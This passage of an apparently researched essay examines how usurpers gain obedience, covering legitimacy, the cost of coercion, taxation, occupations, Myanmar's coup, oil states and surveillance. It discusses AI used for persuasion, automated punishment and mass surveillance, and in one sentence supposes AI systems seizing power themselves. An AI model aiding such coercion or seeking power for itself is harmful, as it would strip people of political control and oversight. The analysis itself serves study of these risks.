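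In that paper, Przeworski, in *Some problems in the study of the transition to democracy*, imagined a member of the ruling group who is deciding whether to join a move for reform that needs a certain number of supporters to succeed. If he joins and too few others do, he suffers for it. If he stays out and the others succeed, he is on the losing side. Suppose he puts the chance of success at *p*. Call his loss from joining a failure *a*, and his loss from missing a success *b*. Leaving aside the case where his own choice decides the outcome, he does better to join only if

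*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *a*, or *p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If joining a failed move would cost him four times as much as missing a successful one, he needs to be more than 80 percent sure of success before he joins. If he stops believing in the regime, and this doubles what he would lose by missing a successful move, the threshold drops to about 67 percent. But if he thinks the chance of success is 5 percent, he will still do nothing.

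Poland's Communist regime, for example, survived for decades because there was no alternative. In *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes*, Przeworski (2022) recalls that most Poles opposed the regime, but nobody believed it could fall, because the Soviet army would not allow it. The number of opponents began to matter only when it became clear that the Soviets would not or could not intervene.

Przeworski left legitimacy one role. When its loss becomes visible, through mass unrest or a general refusal to obey, insiders learn that something is about to happen and that it may be dangerous to be left behind. The approaching death of a regime's founder or an economic crisis can have the same effect. On this account, a collapse of belief matters because it changes what people expect one another to do, so private disbelief has very little effect.

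Marquez (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, argues that explanations based on legitimacy conceal quite different, and often inconsistent, accounts of why people obey, and that social scientists should replace the word with those accounts. A policeman, for instance, might follow orders because he wants his pension, because he expects his colleagues to follow them, or because he thinks the orders are lawful. Calling his government legitimate doesn't identify his reason, and each reason would fail under different conditions. If he obeyed for his pension, he would stop if the money ran out, whereas if he obeyed because he expected his colleagues to, he would stop if he saw them desert.

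This is a good reason to be suspicious of explanations that attribute a regime's fall to its loss of legitimacy. Belief can still matter, since a policeman who obeys because he thinks his orders are lawful is acting on a belief about the right to command. Przeworski's argument is more damaging to the view that legitimacy matters, because it explains how a regime can survive when hardly anyone believes it is legitimate.

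### Whether officials believe

Even if Poland's regime lacked believers among the public, it still needed people to run it. Weber had already said that a ruler with helpless subjects needs some basis for his relations with his staff. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe went further in *Constructing Social Theories* (1968), arguing that a ruler's power is legitimate to the extent that he can call on other power holders to back him up when someone resists. For example, a tenant who thinks an eviction is unjust must still leave if the judge and the police accept the landlord's claim.

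Counts that Przeworski cites give this some support, since only about one in eight breakdowns of autocracies comes from mass protest. Officials matter particularly in the first months after a seizure of power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz point out in *How Dictatorships Work* that the group that seizes power often doesn't take over the bureaucracy, courts, police and army. People the previous rulers hired still fill many of the posts. A new ruler can threaten them or raise their pay, but in the meantime much depends on whether they regard his orders as valid.

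Military coups offer a small example. When officers seize power together, they usually make the highest-ranked among them dictator, which Geddes and colleagues attribute to strong norms about the chain of command. The officers still respect rank even though they have just broken the law to overthrow a government. Marquez could answer that rank is just a convenient way for armed men to agree on a leader, and this case doesn't rule that out.

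Officials can also do their jobs without believing in much. Przeworski tells of a friend who asked the dean of economics at the University of Havana whether what Marx wrote in *Capital* was true. She shrugged and replied that it was in the programme, so she taught it. Such routine may keep an administration going under a new ruler for a long time, although firing on a crowd is harder for an official than teaching Marx.

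### What frightened people tell pollsters

Asking people under a dictatorship what they think can't settle these arguments, because many are afraid to answer honestly. The absence of protest can't settle them either. Przeworski observes that riots in Paris show that people reject their government, but quiet in Beijing could reflect either acceptance or fear.

Researchers have tried to get around this with list experiments. They randomly split a sample in half. One half sees a list of, say, three harmless statements, and the other sees the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the president". Respondents say only how many statements apply to them, so nobody can tell which ones. If the average is 1.2 in the first half and 2.0 in the second, the difference of 0.8 means about 80 percent support the president.

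This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If each half contains 800 people and their answers have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points, compared with 2 or 3 points for a direct question put to all 1,600.

For *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, Timothy Frye and colleagues used the method in Russia in early 2015 and estimated support for Putin at around 80 percent, within ten points of what people said when asked directly. When they repeated the work between late 2020 and mid-2022, they estimated his support at 10 to 20 points below the direct polls. They also ran lists in which the added statement was not sensitive, and people undercounted there too, so some of the apparent hidden opposition was probably a side effect of longer lists.

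In China the gap looks larger. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found that over 90 percent of respondents approved of the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 percent did in list experiments. Even the lower range would be a respectable result in a free election. So fear inflates the polls, but it seems unlikely to account for all the support these two governments report.

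Support is still not the same as legitimacy. Someone who truthfully says he supports the president may think the president has a right to rule, but he may also support him because he likes his own pension or can't picture anyone else in the job. Przeworski doubts that people always know which of these reasons is theirs. He retells a Polish joke in which Comrade Kowalski, pressed by a party secretary for his opinion on American imperialism, replies that he has one but doesn't know whether he agrees with it.

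### Gaining legitimacy after a seizure

A regime that begins violently can still gain acceptance later. Hume thought that nearly every government on record had begun in conquest or usurpation, and that people came to accept such governments over time. In 2006, Przeworski and Jennifer Gandhi wrote that dictators are dictators because they cannot win elections. Przeworski has since taken this back, reasoning that some autocracies must have enjoyed wide support for at least part of their history.

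Performance seems to be the most common route to legitimacy. China's Communist Party sent the army against protesters in 1989 and then, according to studies Gerschewski cites, won back public support through growth, nationalism and ideology. Average Chinese incomes have risen sixfold since 1978. Przeworski finds it hard to believe that support for the party comes from manipulated information when people can see how their own lives have changed.

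But support that depends on results can also disappear. Mexicans who remembered the good years kept voting for the party that had ruled for decades, but a younger generation without those memories voted it out in 2000. East Germany's rulers had promised a utopia. In the 1970s they came under pressure to deliver better living standards instead, and they failed. Citizens who compared the official claims with what they saw became disenchanted, which Gerschewski counts among the causes of the regime's collapse.

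Ideology is less vulnerable to a bad harvest, and Gerschewski suggests that it can spread because each new believer makes the next one easier to persuade. North Korea still had some diversity of political views in the early 1950s. Juche, the state doctrine, first appeared in public in 1955 and then spread quickly across the country. A dense system of prison camps grew up in the same years, so it is hard to say how many converts were sincere.

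Fear can come to resemble consent. Przeworski describes people who learn not to do or say certain things and eventually stop noticing that they are avoiding them. They obey by instinct and feel no loss of freedom. La Boétie said much the same of people born under a tyranny. Such habits aren't legitimacy in Weber's sense, but they are as useful to the ruler in practice, because he can go for long periods without using force.

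A usurper's lack of legitimacy is most dangerous to him early on, while officials and citizens still remember that someone else had the right to give orders. If he stays in power through those years, how he took it matters less and less.

### Persuasion by AI

AI might shorten that early period by making people easier to persuade. In the largest trial so far, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training the models to persuade made them up to 51 percent more effective. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate.

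In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections. In Canada and Poland, a conversation moved opposing voters by about ten points. In the United States, it moved likely Trump voters by about four points, still more than political advertising usually achieves. Stronger models have since replaced those tested.

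The conditions in these trials were very different from those a usurper would face. The participants had volunteered to talk, nobody was threatening them, and the subject was a policy or a candidate. Neither trial tested whether a chatbot could convince people that a man who had just cancelled an election had a right to rule them. People who know that the government controls the chatbot might discount what it tells them. But if the government controlled every chatbot, there would be no rival chatbot, and few people could check the government's claims.

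The record of older kinds of propaganda is a reason for caution about how much AI propaganda would help a ruler. Przeworski knows of no evidence that manipulating information has ever saved an autocrat who would otherwise have fallen, and suspects that it achieves little when things are going badly. AI may help a ruler more by making the country richer, because people who are visibly better off need less persuading. They would then tolerate him because of the reward, and only as long as he kept sharing the gains.

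Governments already use AI for purposes other than persuasion. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traced six systems in use in countries including China, Russia, Israel and the United States. All six are used to watch, sort or target people, and none is used to win their support. The paper covers cases chosen partly because public documents were available, so the sample can't show how common AI persuasion is.

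A usurper could also use AI messaging to secure obedience without creating any legitimacy. In Przeworski's model, an official holds back if he thinks too few others will act. A ruler who could talk privately with every senior official through a chatbot could tell each of them that the rest had already accepted the new order. Each official would need to believe only that the others would obey, not that the ruler had a right to rule.

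## What it costs to make unwilling people obey

A ruler whom nobody considers legitimate can still get obedience, but it takes more resources. How much more depends partly on his police and prisons, and partly on how many people disobey at once. A police force that easily controls a country one year can be nearly useless the next because far more people are disobeying at once, even if neither the police nor the subjects' opinion of the ruler has changed.

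### When obeying pays

Economists usually model disobedience as a gamble. Feld and Frey, in *Trust Breeds Trust*, credit a 1972 paper on tax evasion by Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo with shaping this approach. In its simplest form, a person obeys if

*p* × *F* > *g*

Here *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* is what she would lose if punished, and *g* is what she would gain by disobeying. If evading a tax would save her 10 and she would lose 100 if punished, she pays the tax as long as she thinks the chance of punishment is above 10 percent.

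The ruler also has to punish the right people, because indiscriminate terror can frighten a whole population without giving anyone a reason to obey. If people who obey still face a risk *q* of punishment, they are better off obeying only if (*p* − *q*) × *F* > *g*. Suppose the police punish 12 percent of evaders but also 5 percent of the people who paid. Paying then lowers a person's risk by only 7 percentage points, and she does better to evade.

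A subject's risk of punishment also depends on how many others disobey, because a ruler can punish only so many people. For example, a ruler might have one million subjects and be able to punish 10,000 of them a year. Each subject gains 10 by disobeying and loses 100 if punished.

| People who disobey | Risk of punishment for each | Expected penalty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 100 | Obey |
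| 50,000 | 20% | 20 | Obey |
| 100,000 | 10% | 10 | No difference |
| 500,000 | 2% | 2 | Disobey |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 | Disobey |

If fewer than 100,000 people disobey, each of them would be better off obeying, so their number shrinks until almost nobody is left to punish. If everyone disobeys, each person's risk of punishment is only 1 percent, so nobody has a reason to stop. The same police and the same penalty can therefore sustain either near-total obedience or universal disobedience.

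A usurper usually inherits the obedient outcome, because people were already paying their taxes when he took over. To change that, about 100,000 of them would have to stop paying at roughly the same time, and anyone who stopped early would almost certainly be punished. Przeworski's official faces the same problem and won't join a move for reform until he is sure that enough others will.

Mass disobedience stops being a stable outcome once the ruler can punish more than 100,000 of the one million people a year. Even if everyone disobeyed, each person would face a risk above 10 percent, and would do better to obey whatever the others did. For most of history, a ruler who wanted to punish ten times as many people had to hire roughly ten times as many police and jailers. If software could spot an unpaid tax and freeze the evader's bank account, the hundred-thousandth punishment would cost hardly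 more than the first, and people could no longer protect one another by disobeying together.

In theory, the original 10,000 punishments would be enough if the penalty were raised above 1,000. But a worker in prison pays no taxes, and someone who faces death for a small offence has little more to lose by rebelling.

Rulers can also manage with a smaller force if they concentrate on a few people at a time. If the ruler in the example turns his whole force on one district of 50,000 people, each of them faces a risk of at least 20 percent and gives in. He can then move on to the next district, provided people in the first believe he would come back if they disobeyed again. The policy scholar Mark Kleiman recommended much the same tactic to American police in *When Brute Force Fails* (2009). The tactic works only if the ruler knows who has disobeyed, which is one reason surveillance matters so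 much to coercive rulers.

### Paying because others pay

The political scientist Margaret Levi thought that most taxpayers choose to pay, whereas the punishment model assumes that they cheat whenever they can get away with it. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), a study of taxation from republican Rome to modern Australia, she called their behaviour quasi-voluntary compliance. It is only "quasi" voluntary because the state will punish those it catches not paying. People choose to pay as long as they think that the ruler is keeping his side of the bargain and that others are paying too, since nobody wants to be the only one who pays. Coercion still matters on this account, mainly because it reassures honest taxpayers that cheats won't get away with it.

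This gives a second reason why obedience can break down. In the punishment model, a neighbour's refusal to pay taxes makes it safer for others to refuse, and on Levi's account it also makes them feel foolish for paying. Levi, Tyler and Sacks (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, argue that a legitimate government can expect this kind of compliance with both taxes and enlistment. But a ruler may get some of it without legitimacy. Levi (2019) distinguishes between reliably providing goods and services and being legitimate, and holds that being trustworthy is at best necessary for legitimacy and never sufficient. A usurper who kept the hospitals open and taxed everyone alike might therefore collect a good deal of money from people who thought he had no right to it.

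It is hard to tell how much ordinary tax-paying is quasi-voluntary. Henrik Kleven and colleagues used randomly assigned audits to study more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). People hardly ever evaded tax on income that an employer or bank had already reported to the tax authority, but they evaded a substantial share of the tax on income that only they reported. They did this even though Denmark is about as trusting a country as any, which favours the punishment model. Matching employers' reports against tax returns is also a cheap form of automated enforcement, and Denmark was already doing it without advanced AI. But it relies on employers to report honestly, and they might not do so for a government in conflict with its own business class.

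### What occupiers have extracted

Military occupation is a good test of how much force can extract, since few people under it think their rulers have any right to be there. *Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman 1996) examines Germany's occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, Japan's empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Liberman found that ruthless invaders could profitably exploit modern industrial nations, although many scholars had expected nationalistic, well-organised populations to make this unprofitable. Development even helped the conqueror, because it gave him more ways to put pressure on people and gave them stronger motives to collaborate. A factory worker who depends on wages and a ration card is easier to coerce than a peasant who can bury his grain. Liberman considered it a conservative estimate that a conquered industrial country was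 worth half as much economically as a committed ally.

German-occupied France is the most striking case. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White's *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (2006) puts French payments to Germany at about 37 percent of French output in 1941 and 55 percent in 1943. These shares are somewhat too high because official output figures miss the large black market. Over the whole occupation, the payments totaled 111 percent of a year's pre-war output. By comparison, Germany's reparations between 1923 and 1931 totaled 83 percent of a year's output, and Germany borrowed more abroad in those years than it repaid.

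Germany got all this cheaply because it left a French government in place at Vichy. That government raised the money through taxes, bonds and printing money, and the German forces used it to buy French goods. French officials collected the taxes from people who were used to paying them. In terms of the worked example, Germany took over a population that was already obedient. The *Wilson Quarterly* (2008) quotes the economists' later judgment that this was probably the most anyone could extract from a country "when a state is left intact".

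Germany did worse when it demanded people as well as money. By the autumn of 1943, about 1.4 million French prisoners of war and civilians were working in Germany, roughly a tenth of the French labour force. According to Occhino and colleagues, compulsory labour service persuaded many Frenchmen to join the resistance. It also left French factories short of workers, and Albert Speer, Hitler's munitions minister, eventually exempted the plants he needed. French output fell during the occupation, but Liberman attributes this to a shortage of raw materials and thinks resistance contributed little.

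*Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein, 2004) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Of 24 completed military occupations since 1815, Edelstein judged 7 successful, 4 mixed and 13 failures. Six of the seven successes came at the end of the Second World War, when the occupied populations needed help to rebuild and several of them feared the Soviet Union more than they resented the Americans. Occupiers need years to achieve anything, and the longer they stay, the more resentment they provoke. Even the successful occupation of Japan took almost seven years and began with 450,000 troops.

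The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Edelstein and Liberman measured different things. Edelstein asked whether an occupation secured the occupier's interests long after it ended, and whether the result was worth the cost. He also counted only occupiers who meant to leave, so he excluded wartime France, the Japanese conquests in Southeast Asia and Soviet-controlled Eastern Europe, which are among Liberman's main cases. People who know the soldiers will go home have good reason to wait them out. A usurper who intends to stay is closer to Liberman's conquerors, whose record suggests that he could profit from unwilling subjects. But most of those occupations lasted only a few years. The Soviet empire lasted over forty, and by the 1980s it was no longer obviously profitable for Moscow.

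### Effort, care and invention

People who are afraid to disobey openly can still work slowly or badly, or break a machine and call it an accident. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984) that threats make people work hard but not very carefully. An overseer can count how much cane a slave has cut, but can't easily tell whether a skilled craftsman is doing his best. Terrified craftsmen also make more mistakes, so masters tended to motivate skilled slaves with rewards, including the chance of freedom.

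Soviet labour camps also turned to rewards. Their administrators offered better rations and shorter sentences to prisoners who exceeded their quotas, and by 1950 they were paying wages. Imprisoned engineers worked in special design bureaus in much better conditions than other prisoners. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev developed a successful bomber in one of these bureaus and was released soon afterwards.

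For routine industrial work, the losses may be modest. German wartime surveys usually rated French workers 80 to 100 percent as productive as German workers. Occhino and colleagues warn that racial prejudice may have biased these surveys, since they rated workers drafted from other countries far lower. If the figures are roughly right, unwillingness reduced the French workers' output by at most about a fifth.

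Lost invention probably hurts a ruler more in the long run, and it is much harder to measure. He can punish an engineer for missing a quota, but not for keeping a good idea to herself, because he doesn't know she had it. An occupier who plans to stay four years can ignore this, but a regime that plans to last for generations would gradually fall behind freer rivals unless it could get its new ideas from machines.

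### Myanmar since the 2021 coup

After Myanmar's army overthrew an elected government in February 2021, millions of people walked out of their jobs and refused to pay for electricity. By September, 97 percent of people in Mandalay and 98 percent in Yangon had stopped paying, according to figures from the opposition's shadow government reported by the journalist Paddock. The opposition had an interest in high numbers, but the tax authority's own figures also show a steep loss of revenue. Myanmar Now's *Tax revenue falls by more than a third under coup regime* reports a 35 percent drop from the previous year in the fiscal year that included the regime's first eight months. The pandemic and the collapse of business after the coup must account for part of that drop.

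At first the regime sent soldiers to collect unpaid electricity bills. Bangkok Post's *Myanmar soldiers collecting bills at gunpoint* describes four soldiers who pounded on a schoolteacher's door over a single overdue bill. She paid at once, but no army can send four men to every household in a country of more than 50 million people.

In 2022 the regime turned to an easier method and ordered the power company to cut off customers who didn't pay, Frontier Myanmar's *Electricity boycott buckles in Yangon but powers on in the Dry Zone* reports. The company worked through Yangon's townships, and by late in the year very few people there were still refusing. One retired teacher who had joined every strike she could gave in when the company cut off her power, and paid about 2 million kyat in arrears, nearly 1,000 dollars at the official rate.

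The boycott held in much of Sagaing and Magway, two regions where armed resistance was strong and bill collectors didn't dare visit. Both outcomes in the worked example therefore occurred at the same time under one regime. The example doesn't match perfectly, because some people had reason to fear paying. In Mandalay, a bomb at an electricity office killed an employee and a woman who had come to pay her bill.

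The regime also had income that didn't depend on its people's cooperation. The Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, points out that the regime's gas revenue rose after activists persuaded the French company TotalEnergies to leave the country, because the regime took over part of the company's stake in a gas project for free. According to BTI's *Country Report 2026* (2026), the regime also printed money to pay for military operations.

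The economic cost to the country has been high. The World Bank's *Shock Amid Fragility* (2026) reports that the economy shrank by 2 percent in the year to March 2026, inflation reached nearly 25 percent in April, and the government ran a deficit of 5.5 percent of national output. Five years after the coup, tax collection was still weak and the government relied on state-owned companies for revenue. Power stations met only about half of daily demand. An earthquake in 2025 and a jump in fuel prices in 2026 explain some of this. But the World Bank also found that firms were struggling to hire, partly because of military conscription. The regime was therefore taking workers out of the economy to force the rest of the country to obey.

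Myanmar's military was still in power in late 2026. A military-backed government took office in April after a disputed election, and the general who led the coup now calls himself president. In September, YAC News' *Five years after the coup, Myanmar's resistance holds more than a third* (2026) reported that the opposition held more than a third of the country. In November, the army captured a resistance headquarters and ten other bases in the south, according to state media reports cited in ABC News' *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition* (2026). DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026) reported that two weeks later the Kachin Independence Army, an ethnic force, took an outpost in the north and cut a military supply route from Mandalay. After almost six years, one of the broadest campaigns of non-cooperation in recent history had made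 the generals much poorer but had not removed them. This fits the claim that forcing unwilling people to obey is expensive, and counts against the stronger claim that rulers fall when people refuse to cooperate.

### Rulers who need few workers or taxpayers

Myanmar's generals would be much safer if they could do without their subjects' labour and taxes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could put governments in roughly that position. On their account, states have served people's interests fairly well largely because they depended on people for labour, taxes and military service. A state that needs skilled workers has to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. They add, citing Levi, that even collecting taxes and keeping order depend on widespread voluntary compliance. If AI systems did most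 of the work, the profits they generated would replace wages as the main source of revenue, and a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens or taking away their rights.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss of human influence that requires neither a coup nor scheming by AI systems. Their reasoning applies at least as well to a ruler who seizes power by force. He would have fewer orders to enforce, because he would need most people only to stay out of his way. People would also gain less by disobeying, because staying out of the way is a smaller burden than handing over a third of their wages.

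The dependence could reverse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if people lose their jobs to AI and live on state payments, the state gains economic leverage over them. Stopping a payment is easier than cutting off a household's electricity, and a computer could stop a million payments in an afternoon. That capacity would far exceed the 100,000 punishments a year at which mass disobedience stops being safe in the worked example.

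The argument is weaker on timing. After seizing power, a usurper would go through a dependence period in which he still needed many people to cooperate. AI might replace accountants and programmers years before robots could replace the people who repair power lines, and until then strikes and boycotts could hurt him. AI systems that seized power for themselves would face a similar problem.

A ruler who no longer needed people's work would still need them not to attack him. Resistance fighters in Myanmar blew up transmission towers to cut off the military's electricity, and data centres depend on the same kind of towers. To prevent such attacks, he might get better guards or try to keep people content. Kulveit and colleagues expect the first, since AI would also make police and armies cheaper.

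### Oil states as a test

Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-powered state with a rentier state, which lives mainly on payments from abroad for resources such as oil and needs little from its people. A government that barely taxes its citizens has less reason to listen to them, and it can use its resource income to keep the elite and the army loyal. If not needing taxpayers makes a ruler secure, oil-rich autocracies should last longer than other autocracies.

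Oil income probably does help authoritarian rulers stay in power, though researchers have argued over it for more than two decades. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters were less democratic than otherwise similar states. Benjamin Smith found in 2004 that oil-rich regimes in the developing world lasted longer and faced fewer protests and civil wars, and that they didn't become noticeably more fragile when oil prices crashed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons confuse the effects of oil with other differences between countries. They followed individual countries over many decades and found that growing oil income didn't make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from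 foreign companies and began to keep most of the profits. That explanation is reasonable, because oil can't make a ruler less dependent on taxpayers if foreign companies keep most of the profits.

*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), by Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes, is the most useful study for judging the AI comparison. It found that when an autocracy's oil income rose, the regime became less likely to fall to another autocratic group, but no less likely to give way to democracy. Military spending rose too, which suggests that oil protects rulers largely by paying for soldiers who might otherwise stage a coup. The results give less evidence that rulers benefit from not needing taxpayers, which is the benefit *Gradual Disempowerment* emphasises.

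Oil-rich rulers also still pay for their people's goodwill. Saudi Arabia's king didn't need his subjects' taxes, but he evidently still worried about what they might do. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, he announced about 130 billion dollars of new spending on housing, wages and benefits.

A ruler with advanced AI could therefore probably become more secure than the rulers of oil states, because those rulers still depend on soldiers and oil workers. The Shah of Iran had one of the world's largest oil incomes when his oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978. Output fell by more than half within weeks, and he left the country in January. A usurper whose income came from AI would be vulnerable to the same kind of strike as long as human technicians ran his data centres and power stations.

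## Surveillance, hidden opposition and revolt

Iran's oil workers could hurt the Shah in 1978 because thousands of them stopped work together. Most people under a coercive ruler can't organise on that scale. They hide their opposition from the police, and therefore from one another, so nobody knows how many would join a strike or a march. This uncertainty protects the ruler. But he doesn't know either, because people who fear him tell him what he wants to hear, so he can be unprepared when his opponents discover how many they are. Surveillance would help him most if he could use it to identify his opponents before they found one another.

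### Why revolts come as a surprise

Economists use the term "preference falsification" for concealing one's real views under pressure. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used it to explain why nobody had foreseen certain major revolutions. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. If a minor event makes the opposition look a little larger, a few of these people speak up, which makes the opposition look larger still. A government that seemed unshakeable can then lose its support very quickly.

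Suppose, for example, that ten people differ in how many others must already be protesting before they join. One would protest alone, eight are waiting for 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 others, and the last would never join. At first, only one person protests. Now suppose that one of the people waiting for two others becomes slightly bolder and needs only one. She joins, and each new protester then brings in the next until nine of the ten are protesting. Surveys of the group's opinions before and after she became bolder would show almost no difference.

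The same example shows how little repression a well-informed ruler might need. If the police had quietly arrested the one person willing to protest first, nobody else would have protested, even though eight of the remaining nine would have joined if enough others had.

Something similar happened in Leipzig in the autumn of 1989. A few thousand people joined the Monday demonstrations in late September, about 70,000 on 9 October, and well over 100,000 a week later. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann argued in 1994 that East Germans did not understand how widespread discontent was until they saw one another turn out.

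Kuran's theory explains how a revolt can come suddenly, but it doesn't predict that one will come. Opposition can stay hidden for a ruler's whole life. The theory is also hard to test in advance, since a calm country full of secret opponents looks much like one with none.

### What frightened people tell the ruler

In December 1989 Nicolae Ceauşescu gave a speech from a balcony in Bucharest condemning unrest in the city of Timişoara. Tens of thousands of Romanians had cheered him in the same square in 1968. Party officials had assembled the 1989 crowd, but people in it jeered, and film of the speech shows his shock. He and his wife were executed four days later.

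*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to introduce the "dictator's dilemma", an argument that the economist Ronald Wintrobe made in 1998. The more a ruler frightens his subjects, the less they tell him, and the less he knows about their views, the more reason he has to feel insecure. If Wintrobe was right, repression itself creates a danger for the ruler, much as the old claim about force would predict.

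Gehlbach and colleagues turned the argument into a mathematical model and found that it holds only in part. In their model a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor his opponents know which. Both watch the same public sign, such as whether a crowd cheers. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular one gets them with probability *q*, which rises with repression because frightened people cheer too. If *p* is the chance that he was popular to begin with, then after the crowd has cheered

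chance that he is popular = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

His opponents then decide whether to challenge him. They win only if he is unpopular and hasn't called out his security forces beforehand. Calling them out always saves him but is expensive, though less so in a state that already has a large police force.

The table gives an example with invented numbers. The ruler has a 40 percent chance of being popular, and his opponents challenge him if they think he is more than 30 percent likely to be unpopular.

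| Repression | Chance that an unpopular ruler gets cheers | Chance that a cheered ruler is unpopular | What happens after cheers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 23% | Opponents stay at home and the ruler needs no troops |
| Moderate | 50% | 43% | Opponents challenge him, and he gambles that the cheers are sincere |
| Severe | 90% | 57% | The ruler calls out his forces every time and survives |

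The moderately repressive ruler is in the worst position. Cheers are too weak a sign of support to deter his opponents, but if calling out his forces would destroy, say, half of the value he gets from power, he does better to risk losing power than to call them out. He then loses it 43 percent of the time. The severely repressive ruler learns almost nothing from the cheers, but he doesn't need the information because he is already paying his forces.

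So the dilemma makes a very repressive ruler spend resources on many false alarms, but it gives his opponents no opening. This is better evidence that coercion takes a lot of resources than that coercive rulers fall. However, the security forces in the model always come out when called, and real soldiers sometimes refuse.

Gehlbach and colleagues also found that a ruler can ease the problem by holding elections he partly controls. A victory persuades his opponents that he may really be popular, even though they know he might have cheated. Ceauşescu arguably had no such way to test or display his support.

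Officials also misinform rulers, and the ruler isn't always the one who suffers. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials under pressure to show success reported a grain harvest for 1958 that was nearly twice the real one. The state took grain from the villages based on such figures, and tens of millions of people starved, but Mao stayed in power until he died in 1976.

### How often revolts succeed

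The best-known count of revolts is in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), where Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compare more than 100 nonviolent campaigns with more than 200 violent ones, mostly from the twentieth century. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. Unarmed campaigns attract more people, since few want to risk being killed. Police and soldiers are also less willing to shoot at unarmed people.

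These rates overstate a would-be rebel's chances of success, because they count only campaigns that grew large enough to be noticed. A group that the police break up at its third meeting is left out of the data. Nonviolent campaigns may also be more common where the government is already weak or reluctant to kill, which would explain part of their advantage over violent ones.

Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has declined since 2001. Chenoweth's later figures, reported in Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*, show that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions and 8 percent of violent ones have succeeded since 2010. The Nonviolent Action Lab, Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, says that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. The lab's figure covers a narrower set of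 movements, which may explain the higher failure rate.

In the Peace Magazine figures, nonviolent campaigns are now about four times as likely to succeed as violent ones, up from twice as likely in the original count. Nonviolence has therefore kept its advantage while revolt in general has become harder, partly because participation has fallen. Chenoweth and Shay also found that protesters in mainly nonviolent campaigns now commit incidental violence more often. AI surveillance can't have started the decline in success rates, which began more than a decade before Chinese police bought facial recognition systems in large numbers.

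Large numbers don't guarantee success either. Chenoweth once observed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak. Bahrain's 2011 uprising drew a larger share, but the monarchy survived.

A ruler facing a revolt can also misjudge how much force to use. Davenport, RezaeeDaryakenari and Wood (2022), in *Tenure through Tyranny?*, studied 69 African and Latin American states month by month between 1990 and 2006. They compared how harshly each leader responded to dissent with how harshly leaders normally respond to a challenge of that kind. Leaders who responded more weakly than expected were more vulnerable to coups, while those who responded far more harshly than expected were more likely to fall to revolution.

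Davenport and colleagues argue that other people treat the severity of repression as a signal when they decide whether to move against the leader. Causation could also run the other way, because a leader may respond weakly when he is losing control of his army. If Davenport and colleagues are right, a ruler has to match his response to the real size of the threat, but frightened subjects and officials hide that from him.

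### From informers to cameras

Before computers, a ruler who wanted to know what people said in private had to recruit other people to listen. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, did this more thoroughly than almost anyone. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites an estimate of one spy for every 66 citizens, or roughly 250,000 spies in a country of about 16 million people. China would need more than 20 million spies to match that ratio.

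Few dictatorships could train and pay such a force. Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* points out that a large bureaucracy of human agents may also threaten the dictator who created it. Mass informing damages trust between people and, with it, the economy.

Automated monitoring needs far fewer people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes an August 2018 contract in which a city police department in the Chinese province of Heilongjiang ordered a facial-recognition system to cover at least 30 million people. At the Stasi's ratio, watching that many people would take about 450,000 spies.

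The comparison overstates what cameras can do, because a camera can record who visited whom but not what they said at dinner. A Stasi informer could report the conversation and also sow distrust within a group of dissidents. But even with its informers, the Stasi didn't save the regime in 1989. It had reported the public's discontent to the leadership, and Erich Honecker, who led East Germany until that October, later said he had paid little attention to the reports because he could get the same information from the Western media.

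### What surveillance has done in China

Police buy more AI where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology fails to reduce unrest or even increases it. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which local officials don't control. People in China are more likely to protest in certain weather, particularly on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. The researchers tested whether such weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI than where they had bought less.

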